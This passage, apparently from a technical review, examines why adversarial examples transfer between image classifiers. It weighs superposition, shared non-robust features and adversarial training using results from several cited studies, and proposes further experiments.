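- In the paired condition, each class's inputs were tied to those of a partner class, so that both were active together.
- In the circular condition, the classes formed a ring, and a random point on the ring for each example determined which neighbouring classes were likely to be active.

The hypothesis was that a network arranges features that often occur together so that they interfere as little as possible. If no features tend to occur together, many arrangements work equally well, and the random seed determines which one the network learns. Paired classes should end up at right angles, and the circular condition should fix the order of the classes.

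They trained ten networks per condition and compared all 45 pairs. For each network, they computed the cosine between each pair of class vectors. They measured the similarity of two networks as the correlation between their cosines.

| Correlations in the inputs | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
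| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Circular | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

In the independent condition, attacks almost never transferred between the ten networks, even though all had the same architecture and training and learned the class evidence accurately. This is a problem for both explanations in their simple form, because neither the same predictive features nor the same architecture was enough for transfer. The networks also had to arrange the features in the same way, and in this task the correlations in the data determined whether they did.

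### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with a narrow bottleneck layer just before the class scores. They also report results for STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The main text describes the STL-10 classifiers as transformers too, but the training settings list them as ResNet-50s, because STL-10 has too few labelled images to train a transformer from scratch.

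There is no formula for the best attack on such a network, so they compared two lists for each successful PGD attack. The first gives the overlap of each class vector with the difference between the target and source vectors. The second gives how far the perturbation pushes the image towards each class, based on the gradient of that class's score with respect to the pixels. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for horses and raised the score for ships. They left out the source and target classes because the lists agree on them by construction. The table gives the mean correlation between the lists at an L-infinity limit of 2/255, for different ratios of bottleneck dimensions to classes.

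| Data set | Ratio 0.2 | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

As predicted, the correlation rises as the bottleneck narrows. ResNet-50s and MLP-Mixers (networks built only from fully connected layers) showed the same trend on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

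However, some of this agreement is unavoidable. To first order, the change in a class's score is the inner product of its class vector with the change in the bottleneck, so both lists consist of inner products with the same class vectors. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, any change that raises the target's score relative to the source's must lie within 90 degrees of the target's class vector minus the source's, so the two lists cannot differ much. The correlation describes which other scores move during an attack, but it does not explain why changing each pixel by 2/255 moves the bottleneck so far.

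On CIFAR-10, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent, while ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6 to 89.1 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with a wider bottleneck. But the wider bottleneck also removed most of the overlap between class vectors, and the classifiers remained about as easy to fool. Most of their vulnerability must therefore have come from something else, perhaps superposition in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition.

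The amount of overlap seems to depend almost entirely on the numbers of classes and dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the average absolute cosine between two class vectors was 0.60 or 0.61 with two dimensions and 0.12 with ten, for all three architectures. These values are close to the averages for ten directions evenly spaced around a circle (0.61) and ten directions spread as far apart as possible in a larger space (0.11).

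The data influence which classes lie close together. Transformers trained from different seeds arranged the classes similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between their lists of cosines across the data sets and bottlenecks. In the toy task, paired features lay at right angles, whereas the image classifiers put classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, close together. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the network's confusions, since classes that it often mistakes for each other have similar representations.

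Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on a transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, where it made almost no mistakes. The class vectors ended up about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. If shared overlaps in the last layer cause transfer, attacks on that layer should therefore transfer less between classifiers this accurate. This is still a prediction, because they measured transfer only in the toy task. They also did not check whether different architectures place the same classes close together.

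The last variant used transformers with no bottleneck. Their final layer had 384 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but stronger weight decay made the networks use fewer of them. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay removes one source of vulnerability in the earlier linear example, but it might add another by pushing class vectors closer together. The correlation alone does not show that these networks became easier to fool.

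### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Two of their three experiments used toy networks designed by Elhage and colleagues, which compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then approximately reconstruct the features, setting any negative output to zero. These networks don't classify inputs, so an attack succeeds by increasing the reconstruction error.

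In one experiment, Gorton and Lewis varied how often the features were present. Rarer features interfere less often, so the networks pack more of them into the 20 dimensions. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when features paired up in opposite directions. Paired features interfere little, because each makes the other's readout negative and the output step removes negative values. Elhage and colleagues had already found that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms.

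Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs being attacked, so the effect might not come from superposition alone. The other toy experiment kept the inputs the same and changed the training. Networks trained half on ordinary and half on attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension, with about half the average overlap between features. They were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, which led Gorton and Lewis to conjecture that some arrangements of features are more robust than others.

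In the remaining experiment, Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18s adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a long list. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested other reasons for the lower error. PGD examples activated more directions than ordinary images, with the largest increase in the last stage, where the average rose from 126 to 351.

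Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got different results in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, where they estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over the autoencoder's directions. Adversarial training roughly doubled this number in some networks that separate two classes, but cut it by up to 60 per cent in some that separate ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, while others have to drop some. Both studies rely on autoencoders, whose results depend on how researchers train them, so neither measures superposition directly.

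Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the toy result with the shared-feature explanation. In the same kind of toy network, 30 features had values of up to 6, and the other 70, which Elimadi called non-robust, had values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to pack.

The set-up nearly guarantees this result. The attack's limit was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 or more, which is several times the largest value of a small feature. An attacker could therefore erase or invent any small feature. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards weak signals, but it cannot show that those signals were predictive, because the network has no labels to predict.

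### Whether the attacked direction predicts the class

Superposition combines parts of both explanations. Correlations in the data shape how the features are arranged, which agrees with the shared-feature explanation. But, as the geometric explanation allows, the attacked direction may come from compression and need not be a pattern that predicts the target class. In the attack from A to B, most of the perturbation adds evidence for C. If the evidence for each class is independent, more evidence for C makes B less likely to be correct.

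Training on relabelled images could show how much of a perturbation is of this kind. Training a new network on the attacked input (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) with the label B would encourage it to treat evidence for C as evidence for B, which is wrong on ordinary inputs. Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis ran this test. Gorton and Lewis suggest that relabelled training works on photographs because adversarial perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. They do not explain why a new network would connect those features with the correct class if the features are unrelated to that class. Predictive patterns in the perturbations are still the simpler explanation of why relabelled training works.

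Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The linear classifier with leftover initial weights discussed earlier, for example, has no features to pack together but is still easy to fool. Attacks use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so superposition may matter most in networks that are short of dimensions and be secondary in others.

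## How the training objective changes agreement between architectures

Adversarial training starts from the same images and labels as standard training, but it makes fragile patterns much less useful to a network. If networks share adversarial directions because they use the same patterns, adversarial training should change how much those directions agree.

### Eight ImageNet classifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared four architectures, the convolutional ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. Each had a standard version and an adversarially trained version, called a robust network below.

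To compare two networks, the researchers computed each one's input gradient at the same image. They replaced each gradient entry with 0 if its absolute value was at most 0.00001, and otherwise with +1 or −1 to match its sign. The similarity of two networks is the cosine between the resulting maps, averaged over 100 images that all the networks classified correctly.

If the two maps have n_A and n_B non-zero entries, the cosine is

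(places with the same sign − places with opposite signs) / √(n_A × n_B)

Two networks that are sensitive to the same pixels have a similarity of zero if they agree only half the time on whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the loss. A positive similarity means they tend to agree.

The similarity was near zero between standard networks and between standard and robust ones. It was consistently positive among the robust networks, even between convolutional networks and transformers. Transfer followed much the same pattern. The table gives success rates for untargeted PGD on 500 images, with L-infinity limits of 4/255 and 16/255.

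| Source | Target | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | The other three standard networks | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Each robust network | The other three robust networks | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| Robust Swin-B | All four standard networks | not reported | 78.5% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | 0.4% | not reported |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 | 5.6% | not reported |

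At the smaller size, the robust networks' advantage looks modest, with a transfer rate of 5.8 per cent against 2.8 per cent for standard networks. The researchers divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target, because robust targets are hard to fool. Direct attacks on the robust networks succeeded only 14 to 42 per cent of the time, so their adjusted rate averages about 18 per cent. The standard networks' rate stays near 3 per cent if direct attacks on them almost always succeed, as the one on the ResNet-50 did. Much of the adjusted gap comes from the division. At 16/255, direct attacks fool the robust networks 63 to 95 per cent of the time, and the difference is plain without adjustment.

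Few adversarial examples transferred between the two ResNet-50s, which had different training objectives. The researchers take this as evidence that architecture alone does not explain transfer. The study has no pair of standard ResNet-50s trained from different seeds, so it can't show how much a common architecture helps transfer when the objective is also the same. Among the robust networks, transfer was highest between ViT-B and Swin-B at 16/255 (55 and 57 per cent). Both are transformers from the same earlier paper on adversarial training, so either the architecture or the training recipe could be responsible.

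The researchers also varied the image encoder in a system that answers questions about pictures. The standard encoder was CLIP, which is trained on captioned images. The three robust encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, were made by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP and share its architecture. At a perturbation size of 4/255, attacks made with CLIP fooled the systems with robust encoders at most 0.6 per cent of the time. Attacks made with FARE fooled the SimCLIP system 11.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as direct attacks did (12.8 per cent). Changing the objective was therefore enough to reduce agreement between networks with the same architecture and starting weights. The robust encoders may still agree with one another partly because they all started from CLIP.

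### Why standard networks look unaligned

The near-zero similarity between standard networks is hard to reconcile with the shared-feature explanation. Real networks that use the same non-robust features should show at least some alignment. In the earlier example with one robust and one non-robust measurement, two standard classifiers trained on different samples had a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

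A similarity "near zero" may still be above chance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.0026. A similarity of 0.02 would look like zero on a chart but would be nearly eight standard deviations above chance. If neither map contained zeros, their signs would agree in 51 per cent of places.

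An L-infinity attack moves every pixel by the same amount, so a transferred attack would keep 2 per cent of a direct attack's effect if the target's gradient were equally large at every pixel. If a direct attack needed a size of only 0.2/255, the transferred one would need 10/255, which is within the limits that researchers commonly allow. The study does not give a chance level or test whether the small similarities exceed it, so this answer remains untested.

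Alternatively, a standard network's gradient at any one image may be noisy. Suppose it is the sum of a part of length 1 that all networks share and a private part of length 7 that changes quickly from one image to a slightly different one. The cosine between two networks' gradients is then 1/50, or 0.02. If the private parts were independent, averaging the gradients over 49 altered copies of the image would shrink the private part to length 1 and raise the cosine to 0.5.

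PGD also computes many gradients, but its path leads further into the source network's own weaknesses, and the cosine between networks falls after the first few steps. An attack that averages over altered images is a better test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* includes one, called OPS, which transforms the input while computing the attack. At 4/255, OPS raised the average transfer rate from the standard ResNet-50 to the other standard networks from 2.8 to 14.3 per cent, but raised the rate between robust networks only from 5.8 to 5.9 per cent. This would be expected if averaging removes noise that robust networks do not have.

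The targeted results are stronger evidence, because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular class out of 1,000. At 16/255, PGD on the standard ResNet-50 never made another standard network predict the chosen class. OPS did so 11.7 per cent of the time on average, and 20.2 per cent on ConvNeXt-B. Standard networks with different architectures must therefore share some class-specific directions that PGD does not find. The researchers treat such gains as a property of the attack, separate from the similarity of the networks, but the attack can only exploit directions that the networks already share. They didn't recompute the similarity with averaged gradients, which would test this directly.

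Standard networks could also be unaligned because each relies on a different selection of predictive patterns. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 equally useful fragile patterns, whose directions are at right angles to one another, and each network uses a random 100 of them with equal weight. Two networks would share about ten patterns, and the cosine between their combined directions would be about 0.1. Every pattern used by either network would predict the label, yet most attacks on one network would fail on the other.

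### Small patterns inside larger ones

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose a selection of this kind in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They distinguish non-robust features that respond to an artefact of the data set, unrelated to the visible object, from those that respond to a small part of a pattern people also use, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call the second kind entangled with robust features, because the small pattern and the larger one occur together. A dog has many such parts, and two networks could recognise dogs equally well from different ones.

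A test for entanglement used two ResNet-50s, one trained on a random-label version of CIFAR-10 and the other on a shifted-label version. Both networks should rely mainly on non-robust features. The test images came from image inversion, which alters an unrelated image to match a chosen one in a network's last hidden layer. Ilyas and colleagues used the same method to build their robust images. When the network used for inversion is robust, the inverted image should contain only the robust features that the network uses.

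The table gives each classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images and on images inverted from five other networks, which were adversarially trained with L2 limits from 0 (standard training) to 1.

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Limit 0 | Limit 1/16 | Limit 1/4 | Limit 1/2 | Limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Robust (limit 1/2) | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
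| Random-label | 46.8% | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| Shifted-label | 21.9% | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |

The random-label network scored 21 to 23 per cent on images inverted from robust networks, about twice chance. Robust feature leakage could account for some of this. The shifted-label network, which controls for leakage, beat chance by only one to four points. That is more than the sampling error on 10,000 test images (about 0.3 points), but accuracy might vary by as much between training runs.

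The effect was larger on nine ImageNet classes, where the shifted-label network scored 22 to 24 per cent, compared with the 11 per cent Springer and colleagues give as chance. The nine classes are those of Restricted ImageNet, so if dogs dominate these test images too, a network that tended to answer "dog" could beat 11 per cent. Some entanglement seems likely, but the experiment doesn't show how much of a standard network's vulnerability entanglement accounts for.

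The standard classifier correctly labelled only 58.3 per cent of images inverted from another standard ResNet-50, so even two standard networks with the same architecture seem to share only some of the features they use. It correctly labelled 79.9 per cent of images inverted from a slightly robust network. Springer and colleagues conclude that robust features are more universal, meaning that separately trained networks are more likely to share them.

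However, the inversion had no size limit, which was also a problem with the robust images of Li and colleagues. Images inverted from a standard network look almost the same as the unrelated image they started from, whereas those from a robust network contain visible parts of the target object and should be easier for any classifier to recognise. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell again as robustness rose further and the changes became easier to see.

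The standard classifier correctly classified 69.2 per cent of the images inverted from the network with a limit of 1/2, but the robust classifier scored at chance, 9.9 per cent, on images inverted from a standard network. Standard networks seem to use much of the information that robust networks use, and much that robust networks ignore. This would help explain why the robust Swin-B fooled standard networks 78.5 per cent of the time despite a near-zero similarity. If the robust Swin-B's direction made up one-twentieth of a standard network's sensitivity, the cosine between them would be about 0.05, and a perturbation along that direction would still work if it were twenty times as long as a direct attack.

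The researchers who compared the eight classifiers favour another explanation, that a large untargeted attack damages images for every network. A targeted attack from the robust Swin-B would help decide between the two explanations, but the researchers did not report one.

### Robust networks as sources of attacks

Springer and colleagues also tested their idea on transfer. They attacked CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s of varying robustness, using PGD with an L2 limit of 2, and tried the images on standard classifiers with other architectures. Untargeted attacks succeeded slightly more often when the source had been adversarially trained with a limit of up to 1/8, and less often beyond that. Targeted attacks largely failed when the source was a standard network but worked far better when it had been trained with a limit of about 1/16. Nakkiran's targeted PGD examples, with a limit of 2.5, fooled a new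 ResNet-18 82.5 per cent of the time when the source was also a standard ResNet-18. The contrast suggests that a common architecture helps standard networks share targeted weaknesses, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) ran the largest comparison of source networks in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with an L-infinity perturbation limit of 2/255. Their transfer tests used four small source networks (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny) and eight larger targets, seven convolutional and one transformer. Each network had a standard and a robust version.

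Their attack follows integrated gradients instead of the gradient at a single image. It adds up the gradients at several brightness levels, from black to the full image, and carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. They limited the perturbation to 16/255 and used 2,000 images, two from each class. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

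| Source | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise that robust networks were most vulnerable to attacks made on other robust networks. Comparing robust and standard targets under the same attacks is a little unfair, because robust networks are less accurate to begin with, at only 59 to 69 per cent on ordinary images. Comparing the two sources on the same targets avoids this problem. Replacing a standard source with a robust one lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 points and that of standard targets by only 6. Robust networks are therefore somewhat better sources in general, but much better against one another.

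The pattern held within and between families of architectures. When both source and target were robust, average accuracy was 9.0 per cent between convolutional networks and 12.0 per cent between the two transformers (a single pair). Given the number of pairs of each kind, these averages imply about 22 per cent for pairs that mix a convolutional network with a transformer. So attacks still transferred better within a family after adversarial training. Attacks on standard networks transferred well between close relatives, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201.

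Awad and colleagues attribute the results to the parts of an image that the networks rely on. On a photograph of an ostrich, integrated gradients highlighted the head, body and legs for the robust DenseNet121, but feather texture and patches of background for the standard version. They infer that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, so an attack on those parts affects them all. A few example images cannot establish this, but it is consistent with the results of Springer and colleagues.

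Two features of Awad and colleagues' design may exaggerate the effect of the objective. First, they used an untargeted attack at 16/255, and according to the study of the eight classifiers, success in that setting may reflect general damage to the image. Second, they downloaded pretrained weights for the standard networks but trained the robust ones themselves, with one recipe for all the convolutional networks and another for the transformers. Some of the extra agreement between robust networks could therefore come from sharing a recipe. This is less of a concern because the robust networks among the eight classifiers came from three different papers and still aligned.

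### Whether robust networks learn the same representations

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, compared the internal representations of networks with different architectures. Researchers often measure this with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let R and S be tables of two networks' activations, with one row per image, one column per neuron and every column averaging zero. The linear version is

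CKA = ‖SᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖SᵀS‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The value is 1 if one representation is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no neuron in one network has any correlation with a neuron in the other.

According to a blog post about the paper, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, the average similarity between standard architectures on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 0.67. This overstates the agreement because features occur together in photographs. A network that detects a dog's ears and one that detects its fur respond to the same images, so they appear similar. Images inverted from one network contain only the features that network uses, so another network responds the same way only if it uses the same features. On these images, the similarity between standard architectures was quite low, but it increased as the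 networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, and that these overlap asymmetrically with the representations of standard networks.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) later found that this holds only in part. The study used three similarity measures besides CKA and added models trained on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. By every measure, robust networks became more alike on inverted images for all three data sets. On ordinary images, the trend was consistent only for the full ImageNet.

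On ordinary images, however, two networks gave the same answer less often as robustness increased, and lower accuracy could not explain the whole drop. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer. When they replaced the last layer of each of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on ordinary images for 30 epochs, the networks agreed with one another more than the original robust or standard networks did.

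This matters for adversarial directions because an input gradient passes through the last layer as well as the layers below it. Robust networks that represent images similarly could still be vulnerable in different directions if their last layers combine the representations differently. Agreement may also be higher on inverted images partly because images inverted from robust networks contain visible objects.

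### Scarce features or smooth gradients

One possible explanation for the agreement between robust networks is a version of the shared-feature explanation in which adversarial training leaves fewer patterns to use. Suppose an attack as large as those used in training can reverse 980 of the 1,000 patterns in the earlier example, and each robust network relies on all 20 that remain. The cosine between networks then rises from 0.1 to 1 because they all use the same patterns.

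On the other reading, adversarial training itself makes the networks alike by smoothing them. To first order, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity limit of ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient. Adversarial training therefore penalises sensitivity to every pixel, whatever the network uses it for. In the linear example with leftover initial weights, the leftover part adds to this penalty without improving accuracy. Training should therefore shrink it and bring networks with different seeds closer together, much as weight decay did. The maps of the eight classifiers are consistent with this penalty, since the robust networks' gradients were much more concentrated around zero.

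Smoothing of this kind would support the geometric explanation only if the penalty gave different architectures a shared sensitivity that doesn't help predict the label, such as sensitivity to edges and high contrast anywhere in an image. If smoothing only removes sensitivities specific to each network, the remaining direction is the one both networks learned from the data.

Results for slightly robust networks suggest that smoothing explains part of the agreement between architectures. In Springer and colleagues' experiment, the standard classifier did best on images inverted from a network trained with an L2 limit of 1/32. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about a seventh of one brightness level per pixel value. Few predictive patterns can be so fragile that this much noise makes them useless, so the list of usable features probably did not become much shorter. Sharpness-aware training,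 which also smooths a network but uses no adversarial images, likewise removed many quirks without making the remaining features less fragile. Estimates by Bereska and colleagues also count against a shortage of usable features as the full explanation, because adversarial training increased the number of features in some of their networks.

Scarcity becomes more plausible at larger limits. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images falls, which indicates that they have given up useful patterns, and the standard classifier's accuracy on the inverted images also declines. The standard classifier still recognised 69 per cent of the images built from the features of a network trained at a limit of 1/2. The features that robust network kept therefore predict the class for a network that had no adversarial training, which a useless sensitivity produced by the smoothing could not do.

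Separating the two explanations requires changing the data's features without changing the training procedure, or the reverse. To change only the features, several architectures could receive standard training on the original photographs and, separately, on the images from Ilyas and colleagues that retain only robust features. If the networks were more aligned when trained on the robust images, removing the other features would be enough to increase agreement, without any penalty on the gradient. The images should come from several robust networks, because images from just one would reflect the particular features it uses.

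One could adversarially train networks on artificial images with a known number of equally robust patterns, any few of which are enough to identify the class. If the networks agree because robust patterns are scarce, agreement should fall as the number of patterns grows, since the networks could rely on different ones, whereas the number should make little difference if agreement comes from the training penalty.

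A further test would train each architecture on different images with random labels. No pattern in the images would then predict the label, so any alignment above chance between the trained networks would have to come from the architecture and the training procedure. The training perturbations would need to be small, because networks may not be able to fit random labels under a strong attack.
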